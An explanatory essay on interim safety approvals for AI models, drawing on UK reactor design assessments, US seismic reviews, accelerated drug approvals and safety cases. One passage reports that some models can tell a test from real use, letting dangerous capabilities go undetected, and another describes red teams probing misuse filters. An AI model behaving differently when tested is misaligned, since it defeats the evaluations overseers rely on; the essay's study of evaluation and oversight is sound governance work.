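# Interim safety approval for AI systems whose capabilities change between reviews

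## What an interim safety approval consists of

An interim safety approval is permission to use a system within stated limits while named questions about its safety remain open. Nuclear, medical and aviation regulators have each developed versions of it. For example, British regulators have accepted reactor designs on these terms. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar decisions, with the added difficulty that an AI system may gain abilities between reviews.

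Suppose a company has a language model ready for release. Tests have answered eight of its reviewers' ten safety questions. The two open questions are whether the model, given the right software, could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, and whether the filters that stop it from helping with biological weapons would hold against a patient attacker. The tests for both need another ten weeks, and an updated version of the model is due in three months. The reviewers can make the company wait or let it release the model on conditions.

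### The parts

If the reviewers let the system go ahead, they first have to write down exactly what they are approving: this version of the model, with these filters, connected only to a search engine. If they write only the product's name and an engineer later connects the model to a command line, where it can run programs, nobody can tell whether the approval still holds, and the open question about cyberattacks becomes much more pressing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want every certification to list the model version, the safety configuration and how the model reaches users. They also ask auditors to verify that the system they test is the one the company has deployed.

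The next part of the approval is the list of permitted uses. Here, the company may sell the model for office work and programming to two hundred businesses whose identities it has checked. The eight answers depend on that setting. If the approval did not include these limits, a customer could put the model in charge of a payment system and cite the approval, even though nobody considered payment systems when granting it.

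The reviewers also record which tests they accepted as evidence, which version each test was run on, and under what conditions. This record becomes useful only when the system is updated. If the record for question four contains just the word "passed", the reviewers can't tell whether the answer still holds for the new version. They must then repeat all eight tests or accept all eight results on trust.

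The two open questions become deferred items. Each deferred item has an owner, a closing test and a date, and the company sets out in a resolution plan how it will close the item. For the cyberattack question, the owner might be the head of security testing, and the closing test might be that the model, with a command line and three days per attempt, completes none of twenty staged attacks on a practice network. If nobody sets that number in advance and the model completes two of the twenty attacks in week ten, people will argue about whether two is low enough to pass. If the item has no owner, quite possibly nobody will book the practice network needed for the test.

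Compensating measures limit the risk while the items are open. Withholding the command line deals with the first item fairly well. The second is harder because the filters themselves are in doubt, and adding more filters of the same sort would depend on the same unanswered question. Checking customers' identities and having staff read suspicious conversations would avoid that problem. Companies have already released models on roughly this basis. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers in 2025 could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

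Last, the approval needs to specify when it ends. It might lapse after ninety days, when the updated version ships, or when someone bypasses the filters, whichever comes first. Without an expiry date or a re-review trigger, an interim approval becomes a full approval by default. The model stays on sale, the deferred items are postponed again, and withdrawal becomes harder as more customers depend on the product.

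### Full approvals, exemptions and pilots

With a full approval, the reviewer has an acceptable answer to every question before the product is released. The US Food and Drug Administration approves high-risk medical devices this way, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined its regime as a model for AI. Developers agree on a testing protocol with the agency and must demonstrate safety and efficacy at a series of stages, before they test on people and again before they sell. The burden of proof is on the developer throughout. It should stay there under an interim approval, so the company in the example still has to answer all ten questions but has more time for two of them.

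An interim approval differs from an exemption because the applicant must still meet the requirement later. If the reviewers had exempted the model from the cyberattack question, no test would be due in week ten, and no one would have reason to withhold the command line in the meantime.

A pilot is limited use for the sake of learning. Interim approvals often come with similar limits, so the two can look identical from outside. A staged release, in which a company gives a model to a few vetted users first and to others later, could be either one. It counts as an interim approval only if a list of open questions must be resolved before the next group gets access.

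### What the reviewer of an AI model is looking at

The phrase "this version of the model" needs explaining. A model's weights are numbers, learned in training, that play a large part in determining its output for a given input. Developers first train a model on vast amounts of data, then refine its abilities and behaviour in post-training. Improvements increasingly come from post-training, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer, neither of which requires building a new model from scratch.

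Developers also usually connect a model to tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and to scaffolding, which is software that helps it perform certain tasks, for instance by splitting a job into steps. The model and these components together make up the system, and the same set of weights can be used in many different systems.

A model's safety score can change with the scaffolding around it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models called directly with the same models inside several scaffolds, using about 60,000 test results. Its scorecard gives a safety score for each configuration instead of one per model, and marks in red any drop of more than five percentage points from the direct score. Some of the change may come from the tests themselves. For example, a safety instruction may assume multiple-choice questions while the scaffold calls the model in another format.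 Even so, a reviewer with only the direct score does not know how safe the model will look in the configuration customers get.

Evaluators run capability evaluations, such as the staged attacks in the example, to find out what a model can do. A model's failure on one of these tests means little unless we know how hard the evaluators tried to get it to succeed. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through better instructions, more attempts, suitable tools and more computing time. A model that fails a task when asked once in plain words may manage it on the fortieth attempt with a command line. Some models can also tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues say this has become more common and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

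Many developers tie evaluation results to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is that a model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The safeguards are filters, access rules, monitoring, and security against theft of the model's weights. If an evaluation can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can hold the model back or apply the stronger safeguards as if it had.

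### The safety case

A safety case helps reviewers get from test results to a decision. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two. The top claim is split into smaller ones until each is small enough to test.

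Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work one through for an imaginary AI assistant. Without safeguards this assistant could give real help to a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who wants to cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore can't argue that the model lacks the ability and has to argue that the safeguards are good enough. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, works through a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long each success takes. A quantitative model then converts those hours into risk. If R₀ is the expected harm in a world without the assistant and R₁ the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant on the market, the developer must show that

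R₁ − R₀ < T,

where T is the most added harm it will accept.

Showing this on release day is not enough, because attackers keep looking for ways in. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer needs up to a month to repair a weakness or restrict access, a figure they call arbitrary. The evaluations must therefore bound the risk a month ahead, and the developer must act when that forecast approaches T. If it waited until the current risk reached T, the risk could stay above T for the whole month of repairs. The argument also depends on the claim that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is deployed.

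In these terms, a deferred item is a claim that does not yet have adequate evidence. Compensating measures can deal with the gap in two ways. Withholding the command line narrows the approved use, so the argument does not currently depend on the claim about cyberattacks with a command line. Having staff read suspicious conversations keeps the claim about the filters in the argument but gives it weaker support, so this second kind of measure should have a shorter deadline.

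### The assumption of a fixed object

All of this assumes that the approved system stays the same. Lee and colleagues contrast AI with aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification. AI developers keep retraining their systems, refreshing the data, combining models and adding tools, and each change can invalidate earlier evidence. A company that builds its product on another firm's model may not even learn that the model has changed. The difference is one of degree, because Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with operational drift and uncertain risks. But in those fields the safety argument stays largely settled until the next design change or certification cycle, while an AI system may change again within days.

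Some changes are safeguards, so forbidding changes would not solve the problem. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a hypothetical developer retrains both the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. Strictly speaking, the system that the red team tested on Monday is no longer in use on Tuesday, but freezing Monday's version would leave known vulnerabilities unfixed.

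The opening example has the same problem over a longer period. The two missing answers arrive in week ten, and the updated model arrives in about week thirteen. The company will have closed its deferred items for a version with three weeks left to run. The answers may not hold for the updated model, and the ninety-day expiry only ensures that someone asks whether they do.

Brundage and colleagues think an audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they propose that a certification lapse or drop in status automatically after a material change. They concede that there is no consensus on what counts as material, such as how large a capability gain should force a new review. The Ada Lovelace Institute had earlier suggested that developers document planned and foreseeable modifications at the first risk assessment. This helps much more with expected updates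 than with unplanned abilities.

### Who gives the approval

As of late 2026, the reviewer is mostly the developer itself. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. In the United States, government review before release is voluntary under an executive order of June 2026. The White House finalized a framework for the testing in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. Later that month, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a set of safety standards, also voluntary, as CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

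The federal centre that assesses new models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of December 2026.

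So the applicant and reviewer for an interim approval are often colleagues. The owner of a deferred item, the person who judges its closing test and the person who wants the product out on time may all answer to the same chief executive, who can extend a deadline without asking anyone outside the company. A bill introduced in Congress on November 10 would add a government reviewer before a model's first release and before deployment of a substantially modified version (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, 2026). The bill is now before House committees.

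## Approving a system with items left open

In December 2011 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) approved two reactor designs on an interim basis, with dozens of safety questions still open. It published the questions, the companies' plans for answering them and, later, its reasons for closing them, so an outsider can follow a question from start to finish. ONR was independent of the applicants, and nobody could start building a reactor without its consent.

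### What interim acceptance allowed

ONR reviews new reactor designs through Generic Design Assessment. The assessment is generic because it judges a design for any site within a stated range of conditions, and leaves matters such as the sea wall until someone has chosen a site. The process began in 2007 and is still in use. In September 2026 the government directed regulators to begin assessing the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor, as World Nuclear News reported in *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026).

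The first assessments were due by mid-2011, mainly because of national energy goals. According to World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing*, it became clear about halfway through that some technical questions would take longer. The regulator published rules for this situation in June 2010. It would give final acceptance if it was fully content with a design, interim acceptance if it was largely content, and no acceptance otherwise. Interim acceptance went to the AP1000, from the American company Westinghouse, with 51 open issues and to the UK EPR, from the French companies EDF and AREVA, with 31.

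ONR's two approvals, *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000® Reactor* (2011) and *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011), each ran for ten years and came with a list of open issues. Neither gave permission to build. ONR intended to refuse consent for safety-related construction of the nuclear island, meaning the reactor building and supporting buildings such as fuel stores, until the company had resolved every issue and received final acceptance.

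The companies mostly gained certainty. ONR had said it was confident that the designs could be built and run safely in Britain, and its remaining work would concentrate on the listed issues. Meanwhile, a future owner could prepare a site. The company behind Hinkley Point C in Somerset received its site licence on 26 November 2012, eleven days before ONR closed the EPR's last issue, though it still needed separate consent to build.

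### Why a question may wait

ONR's inspectors usually began with a technical query, which asked for a document or an explanation. If they needed further justification on a significant matter, they could raise a regulatory observation. If a problem was serious enough to prevent acceptance, they could raise a regulatory issue. ONR's *Summary of the detailed design assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company LLC* (2011) reports that Westinghouse received more than 1,500 formal questions in all. The 51 open issues remained at the end.

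ONR could defer only problems it judged "significant, but resolvable", and the company had to resolve them before construction of the nuclear island began. If a problem was important to safety but not critical to the decision to start construction, ONR recorded it as an assessment finding and left it for the designer or the future operator.

Some evidence can't exist at the design stage. The EPR's designers had added a simple electronic backup to shut down and protect the reactor if all its computer-based systems failed. Nobody could complete the safety case for this backup until a manufacturer had built and factory-tested it. ONR therefore asked for a detailed specification of the future safety case, which the designers supplied as one of 24 documents. ONR left the final version of the safety case to the operator.

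One of the 51 issues was checking Westinghouse's finished safety report, which the company submitted on 30 March 2011, too late for the inspectors to assess. They had worked from a version dated December 2009 and used Westinghouse's answers to their questions to fill many of the gaps. Deferring this check was awkward because the report was supposed to bring together the arguments about everything else.

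One item arose from the Fukushima accident, which happened in March 2011, when the assessments were nearly complete. ONR postponed its decision until the chief inspector of nuclear installations had reported on the accident in October. In the meantime, it added to each list an issue requiring the designers to address the lessons of the accident. ONR did not have to reopen every topic, because the companies would have to close the new issue along with the rest.

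### The resolution plan and the hold on construction

Before granting interim acceptance, ONR had to find each resolution plan credible. According to its *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment of the Electricité de France* (2012), ONR looked for persuasive arguments that the proposed work would settle the issue in good time, given its scope, methods, timetable and promised documents. The inspectors asked for amendments until they were satisfied that delivering the plan should be enough to settle the issue.

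A company can follow a credible plan, run exactly the experiment it promised, and still find that its equipment works less well than it claimed. Between the approval and that discovery, safety depends on the compensating measure. For the reactors, this was the hold on construction. Few compensating measures are as complete, since an unbuilt reactor has no fuel to overheat, and this one did not rely on the claims in doubt.

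The cooling system of the AP1000 reactor shows how much could depend on one number. If the reactor loses its normal cooling, a heat exchanger in a large tank of water removes the heat that the fuel still produces. The water boils, the steam condenses on the steel containment vessel, and most of it runs back into the tank. Westinghouse claimed that 95% would return, so the tank would lose 5% of the water that boils off. If only 90% returned, the tank would lose water twice as fast.

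ONR asked for evidence to validate the 95% figure and, where possible, for experiments that matched plant conditions as closely as practicable. Westinghouse's *Resolution Plan for GI-AP1000-FS-06* lists three earlier technical queries and a regulatory observation on the matter. The doubt applied to all AP1000 projects. Westinghouse ran physical tests, changed the plant, revised its analysis and altered its claims about keeping the reactor safely shut down. Staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, questioned how long the tank would last given the changes, and cited a minimum of 72 hours without a refill.

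Another issue concerned the AP1000's squib valves, which open when an explosive charge fires. Each charge works only once, so an operator can't test it and then rely on it in an accident. The evidence has to come from other valves and from the design. ONR's *Squib Valve Concept and Design Substantiation* required approved documents showing that the detailed component designs could meet the safety case's requirements and assumptions. Westinghouse ran a common test programme for its Chinese and American plants to show that the valves were reliable and complied with the engineering code, and used the same work in its British submission.

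Inspectors found the EPR's safety case inadequate for the pool that holds used fuel and the compartments around it. The fuel must stay under water, and every pipe connection, door and loading hatch could leak. EDF and AREVA analysed the credible failures and proposed to remove several doors, put a second containment around the tube that carries fuel into the pool, and keep a gate closed whenever the cover over the loading hatch is open. ONR had identified the problem before Fukushima, but the accident made it harder to dismiss as missing paperwork.

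### Closing an item, on time or late

For each EPR issue, ONR required written confirmation that the companies had submitted all the agreed information and answered all technical queries, and that ONR's staff had reviewed the information, identified every relevant modification and judged the response adequate. A separate panel then challenged the case for closing the issue and made the decision. The panel was a sensible addition to ONR's normal process, because an inspector who has spent years asking a company for improvements may find it hard to judge whether the improvements are enough.

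| | UK EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Open issues in December 2011 | 31 | 51 |
| First issue closed | 28 March 2012 | 14 October 2016 |
| Last issue closed | 7 December 2012 | 21 March 2017 |
| Final acceptance | December 2012 | March 2017 |
| Documents submitted during closure | about 450 | about 600 |
| Formal questions during closure | 165 | about 500 |
| Cost of ONR's work during closure | about £7.5 million | about £11.5 million |

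EDF and AREVA already had a customer, the company planning Hinkley Point C, which worked with them on their responses. They received final acceptance within a year. Westinghouse paused the process in 2011 and resumed it in 2014, when NuGen was planning three AP1000 reactors at Moorside in Cumbria.

After the restart, ONR was reporting delays in several topics by January 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulator reports 'slippage' in assessment of AP1000 design* (2016). Near the end, Westinghouse delivered 163 submissions in one reporting period, about a fifth of the total for the closure phase. ONR described the pressure on its staff as considerable, according to World Nuclear News' *Hitachi-GE and Westinghouse set for GDA completion*. ONR then formally closed all 51 issues in just over five months.

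It is unclear whether the deadline affected the judgements. ONR asked hundreds of questions and had been assessing the material for much longer than five months. But ONR wrote in its *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017) that Westinghouse had addressed ONR's comments on the 2010 draft safety report only "to a certain extent". It accepted the final report for the purpose of closing the assessment and said a future operator had a great deal left to do. The closure phase produced 112 new assessment findings, bringing the AP1000's total to 708. Closing an item can mean leaving part of it for someone else to resolve, and a reviewer should record which part.

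Those later items need dates that fit the work. After the EPR assessment, ONR set 17 points in construction by which the operator had to resolve particular findings, but these did not match the operator's own schedule, which had only four hold points. ONR later let the operator propose the timing and discuss it with ONR when agreeing the construction schedule.

The AP1000 design also changed during the pause. ONR had required Westinghouse to freeze the design on paper as of 16 September 2010, but that version already included over 1,500 proposed changes, many not yet fully incorporated into the documents. When Westinghouse set a new reference date of 31 January 2015, it added another 63 changes from the top two of its four categories of possible safety impact, and nine more followed. Westinghouse had to notify ONR of every change in these two categories and get its agreement.

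ONR now tries to avoid such a closing phase. Its *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) says the phase is necessary only "by exception" and warns that design changes and new standards can complicate closure after a long pause.

Without final acceptance, no one could build the nuclear island in Britain. Delay mostly harmed Westinghouse and its prospective customer, and Westinghouse could end it. Builders in China and the United States were already constructing AP1000s. While working on another open issue, ONR found evidence that major vessels might not comply with an engineering code. This could have affected safety at those plants, so ONR alerted the other regulators. A correction would have meant new drawings in Britain, but could have meant altering installed equipment at a construction site.

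### Medicines sold before the evidence is complete

Drug regulators sometimes approve a drug before they have all the evidence on it. Under its accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. The European Union's conditional approvals last one year at a time, and the company must keep supplying the missing evidence to renew them.

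The argument for approving a system with items left open is that people can die while waiting for approval. Someone with a fatal cancer may not live to see a five-year trial finish. That patient bears the risk but also stands to benefit, and can discuss the uncertainty with a doctor. Neighbours of a reactor, by contrast, did not choose the experiment and can get electricity from elsewhere.

Makena, a hormone injection, shows how approving a product with items left open can go wrong. The FDA approved it in February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already given birth prematurely. In a trial of 463 women, a little over a third of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with more than half of those on placebo. The approval relied on fewer early births as a proxy for healthier babies, and the company still had to test for that benefit in a larger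 trial.

The larger trial, of about 1,700 women, ended in 2018, and results announced in March 2019 showed no benefit. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and babies whose mothers took the drug did no better. FDA advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed it a year later. A public hearing followed in October 2022. The FDA withdrew approval on 6 April 2023, so doctors could still prescribe Makena for four years after the results were announced.

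The early approval had also made the trial harder to run. Once American doctors could prescribe Makena, fewer pregnant women had reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Fewer than a quarter of the participants came from the United States, and the drug's makers later argued that the result might not apply to the American women most at risk. The FDA rejected this argument for keeping the drug on sale, but the dispute took time.

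Confirmatory trials often run late. In September 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with incomplete confirmatory trials, about a third of which had at least one trial past its original completion date. In a 2024 *JAMA* paper, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, granted from 2013 to 2017, for more than five years each. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 43%, but the FDA had still converted 63% to regular approval, some of them based on further surrogate measures. Companies had withdrawn another 22%, and the rest were still pending.

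For more than half of these cancer approvals, the deferred question was still unanswered, or had a disappointing answer, more than five years later. Those drugs weren't necessarily useless, since a missing result differs from a negative one. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA clearer power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and a faster way to withdraw approval.

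Similarly, a US government agency can authorise a computer system with known security weaknesses if its owner keeps a plan of action and milestones, which lists each weakness with the work, resources and dates needed to fix it. The system runs in the meantime, so an attacker may find a weakness before the owner fixes it. The US military's certification scheme for contractors, in force since December 2024, limits this practice. A contractor needs at least 80% of the available score for conditional status and can't defer most of the heavily weighted requirements. Conditional status expires if the contractor hasn't closed the plan within 180 days.

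The risk of deferring an item depends heavily on whether anyone is exposed while it is open. British regulators deferred questions while the reactor was still a design, so delay postponed building it, whereas delay over Makena kept a drug on sale that patients were already taking. The same event can raise both kinds of question. After Fukushima, for example, US regulators had to ask about earthquake risks at reactors that were already running. When people are already exposed, the approval needs an end date that takes effect without a new decision, and a compensating measure that works while the question is still being argued.

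### How small doubts add up

A reviewer may find each open item tolerable and still be accepting a lot of risk in total. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the AP1000's 51 issues had a 2% chance of hiding a serious fault, and that the issues were independent. The chance that at least one hid a serious fault would be

1 − 0.98⁵¹ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. With the EPR's 31 issues, it would be 47%.

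Nobody measured that 2%, and the issues were not independent. Ten of the AP1000's 51 issues concerned control and instrumentation, and several of those required a better safety case for related systems. ONR said the significant problems during its assessment came mainly from late information and unclear safety arguments, which could easily have affected many issues at once. If either all 51 issues hid a serious fault or none did, the chance of at least one serious fault would be only 2%, but if there were one, there would be 51.

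A case in between is more realistic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company's analysis is poor throughout, in which case each item has an 11% chance of containing a serious fault. Otherwise the analysis is sound and each item has a 1% chance. The average chance per item is still 2%. The chance of at least one serious fault falls to 46%, but the chance of five or more rises from about 0.35% to nearly 7%.

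With these invented numbers, a reviewer who finds a serious fault in the first item should raise the chance that the analysis is poor throughout from 10% to 55%. The chance of a serious fault in each remaining item then more than triples, to 6.5%. A failed item is therefore a reason to recheck the others, especially those that relied on the same team, software or test data.

For a reactor that has not been built, the 64% would be the chance that there was something serious for further review to find. If a product were already on sale, there would be a 64% chance that customers were using it with a serious fault.

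### A register for an AI model

The company in the opening example has two open questions about its language model, one on cyberattacks and one on its biological-weapons filters. Suppose a customer now asks a third, whether the model leaves out important clauses when it summarises a long contract. The register below uses invented tests and dates. Each item would also have a named owner, preferably someone whose bonus does not depend on the release date.

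| Deferred item | Can the harm be undone? | Compensating measure | Closing test | If the test fails or runs late | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using a command line | Often not | No command line | Model completes none of twenty staged attacks, with three days each, by week ten | Command line stays off | May wait |
| Clauses missing from contract summaries | Usually | Customer checks the contract before relying on the summary | Important clause missing from at most 5 of 500 summaries, by week six | Company switches off contract summaries | May wait |
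| Filters against help with biological weapons | No | Identity checks; staff read suspicious conversations | Red team gets no usable help in 400 hours, by week ten | Model stays on sale unless managers withdraw it | May not wait |

The cyberattack item most resembles the British reactors. The company can sell the model without a command line, and if the item is delayed, the dangerous configuration stays unavailable. However, a customer could write software that runs the model's suggested commands. The company has to prohibit this and monitor for it, and if it can't detect such use, it should not count the item as deferred before exposure.

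Customers are exposed to mistakes in the contract summaries from the first day. Most mistakes are recoverable because the person relying on a summary can check it against the original contract. But people tend to stop checking a tool that is usually right, so this safeguard will weaken over time. That is a good reason to set the test for week six and to have the feature switch off automatically if no result arrives.

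The biological item fails three of the four criteria. The harm could be permanent and would fall mostly on people who never agreed to the risk. Identity checks reduce the number of potential attackers, but a verified employee can still misuse an account, and staff may not read a conversation until the model has already answered. The default is also wrong, because the model stays on sale if the red team reports nothing. Automatic withdrawal in week ten would fix the default but couldn't take back information the model had already given out.

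Some developers have gone ahead while this kind of question was still open, with extra safeguards in place. This company's reviewers could reconsider if tests showed that the model gave a novice little useful help even without filters, since the approval would no longer depend on the filters working. Otherwise they should require the red team's result before any sale. The updated model is due soon after that result, so the company might reasonably skip the current version and prepare the same tests for the update.

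## Endorsed evaluation methods and review for intent

The company in the example wrote its own closing tests, such as the twenty staged attacks. If its reviewers first see a test together with its result, they have to judge both at once, and it is hard to be strict about a test that has just given a good result. They can avoid this by endorsing a method in advance, which means stating that results from a given procedure will count as adequate evidence.

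Endorsing a method also saves work when many applicants face the same question. The reviewer debates the method only once and can then compare applicants' results, and each applicant knows what evidence will be enough before it pays for a study. The reviewer still has to check that the method suits the system, that the applicant followed it, and that no departure from it could have changed the answer. In a review for intent, the reviewer accepts a departure from the method's text if the evaluation still achieved the method's purpose.

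### How an industry method won endorsement

In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators of the country's nuclear plants to recalculate their earthquake hazards with current methods. If the new estimate was well above the earthquake assumed in a plant's design, the operator also had to carry out a seismic risk study. Such a study estimates the frequency of core damage from how often shaking of each strength is likely at the site, how likely each piece of equipment is to fail at that strength, and which combinations of failures would damage the reactor core.

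If dozens of plants had each made their own choices at every step, the NRC could not have compared their results. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded mainly by electricity companies, therefore wrote guidance. NRC staff discussed drafts at more than fifteen public meetings over nine months, and the agency endorsed the final version on 15 February 2013.

NRC's endorsement notice, *Electric Power Research Institute; Seismic Evaluation Guidance*, added four clarifications. In one, NRC told plants to use data about the ground under their own sites as far as practicable. Another supplied missing guidance on how to calculate the shaking at a building's foundations. NRC staff agreed with EPRI that plants could use the regional model of earthquake sources without an update, but for a different reason. EPRI considered the model good enough for ranking many plants,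 while the staff considered it good enough for individual sites and wanted each plant to calculate its own hazard.

The remaining clarification came closest to review for intent. Some plants hoped to rely on an older earthquake assessment instead of doing a new study, and the guidance listed criteria for judging whether the old work was adequate. NRC staff said they would consider the criteria in their "integrated totality" instead of judging an assessment pass or fail on each one, so they might accept an old assessment that fell short on one criterion.

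The endorsed method was optional. Each plant's operator had 60 days to say whether it would follow the guidance or use another approach. The NRC would consider an alternative if the operator supplied enough information to verify it. Where an unusual site required engineering judgement, the NRC wanted the operator to identify that judgement clearly.

The regulated industry had written its own test. This is uncomfortable because its engineers, who know the equipment best, also know which assumptions would be expensive. The NRC protected itself mainly by debating the text in public before any plant had a result to defend. One NRC employee still disagreed with parts of the guidance and filed a formal objection, which the agency disclosed in the notice. In February 2013 the NRC staff also criticised the industry's new model for predicting ground motion, citing its treatment of uncertainty and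 its documentation, and the industry submitted a revision a month later.

### A faster evaluation for plants already running

The full risk studies would take years, and the plants would keep running in the meantime. EPRI therefore wrote a shorter procedure for the equipment that would cool the reactor core and its containment if an earthquake cut off the plant's alternating-current power. The NRC endorsed it on 7 May 2013, after five more public meetings, according to the NRC's notice of that month. A draft, EPRI's *Seismic Evaluation Guidance* (2013), gives the steps:

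1. The operator compares the new hazard estimate with the plant's design earthquake, at frequencies from 1 to 10 hertz. If the design covers the new estimate throughout that range, the plant needs no interim evaluation. Plants with low hazards or only narrow gaps get lighter treatment.
2. The operator lists the installed equipment it would rely on, such as a steam-driven pump, batteries and instruments. One working path for each safety function is enough, and the list leaves out buildings and pipes.
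3. The operator sets a test level. The quick way is to multiply the design earthquake by the largest ratio between the new estimate and the design in that frequency range, up to a maximum of two.
4. Engineers calculate how much shaking each item could withstand with high confidence of a low probability of failure. An item passes if this capacity is at least equal to the test level.
5. The operator reports the results to the NRC, with dates for modifying any item that fell short.

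If the new estimate is 1.5 times the design level at the worst frequency, the equipment must withstand 1.5 times the design earthquake at every frequency, which is more than the new estimate requires at most of them. If the worst ratio is 2.6, the equipment only has to withstand twice the design earthquake, so an item can pass and still be too weak for the new estimate.

The draft also capped the test level at a peak acceleration of 0.75 g, or three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity. In comments on the draft, NRC staff asked EPRI to remove this cap, pointing out that it would have limited the test of the San Onofre plant in California to 1.12 times its design level.

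The NRC's endorsement letter (2013) accepted these dates:

| | Central and eastern US | Western US |
|---|---|---|
| Interim evaluation report | December 2014 | January 2016 |
| Modifications that operators can make without a shutdown | December 2016 | June 2018 |
| Modifications that need a shutdown | Within two outages of the report | Within two outages of the report |
| Full risk study, higher-priority plants | June 2017 | June 2017 |

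Lower-priority plants in the central and eastern states had until December 2019 to complete the full study, about two years later than the NRC had first asked, and some might have until December 2020. The NRC accepted the delay because the interim evaluation would bring earlier improvements, and because seismic specialists were scarce in both the industry and the agency.

The full risk study was thus deferred, and the interim modifications compensated for the delay. Some of the modifications were also deferred. Reactors usually shut down for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, so "two outages" could mean three or four years. Under EPRI's draft, operators did not have to maintain the modifications after completing the full study, and could substitute better ones if the study identified any. Removing a modification makes sense if the study shows that it was unnecessary, but someone has to check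 that first.

### The review of V.C. Summer

V.C. Summer, a nuclear plant in South Carolina, submitted its full risk study in September 2018. The NRC finished its review a year later, eight and a half years after Fukushima. In the NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station, Unit 1* (2019), staff recorded their assessment on a checklist of 16 topics where EPRI's guidance differed from the general engineering standard for such studies or added to it. The topics ranged from the hazard estimate and the models of the buildings to peer review and documentation.

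For most topics, the reviewer enters notes, any deviations or deficiencies and how they were resolved, and the consequences. The reviewer then records whether the work "meets the intent" of the guidance or, if not, whether it is "acceptable on another justified basis". The form has no finding for unacceptable work, so a reviewer would presumably reject work by answering no to both.

For V.C. Summer, all 16 entries for deviations read "None", and staff found that the study met the intent of the guidance. Yet their notes describe several departures. For example, analysts normally measure a component's importance by how much the risk would fall if the component never failed, but the operator calculated how much it would fall if the component were five times stronger. When the NRC asked about this, the operator varied the strength of the 20 most important items and showed that strengthening them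 further would make very little difference. Staff accepted the calculation and added that it gave a better idea of what a real improvement could achieve.

The study also departed from the guidance on peer review, which calls for a final review by the entire team when reviewers examine a study in stages. One team reviewed the earthquake hazard in July 2017, as part of work on two AP1000 reactors at the same site, and another reviewed the rest of the study in April 2018. The two teams did not hold a final review together, but an independent group checked the corrections in August 2018 and considered the results from every part of the study. NRC staff decided that the group's work met the intent of a final review.

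More seriously, the operator had built the earthquake study on an existing model of accidents that start inside the plant. Peer reviewers of that model had made 84 findings, and so many remained unresolved that the earthquake study's reviewers could not assess their combined effect. NRC staff went through the operator's response to each finding and asked for more evidence on the findings that could matter. When the operator then combined its recalculations for several of the weaknesses, the estimated frequency of core damage rose by less than 7.5%, and that of a large early release of radioactivity by less than 0.5%.

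That was thorough work, but the entry for deviations under peer review is "None". Perhaps staff counted a departure as a deviation only if it remained a problem. Anyone compiling these entries across many plants to learn which parts of the guidance were hard to follow would find nothing for V.C. Summer.

### When the results missed the first screen

The finding on intent concerned the quality of the study, not the safety of the plant. The study estimated that earthquakes would damage the core 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ times per year, or about once in 21,000 years, and cause a large early release 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ times per year. Both estimates were about five times the NRC's initial screening values of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁶.

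Staff therefore screened the plant in detail, asking whether it needed any change to comply with existing rules or provide adequate protection, and whether any other change would improve safety substantially at a justifiable cost. For each failure that contributed heavily to the frequency of core damage, they calculated how much that frequency would fall if the failure never happened.

Loss of grid power accounted for 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, more than half of the total. The operator said that strengthening the grid supply or installing an earthquake-resistant source in the switchyard would clearly cost more than it was worth. Staff did not pursue this further and noted that the plant also had backup generators that the study had not counted.

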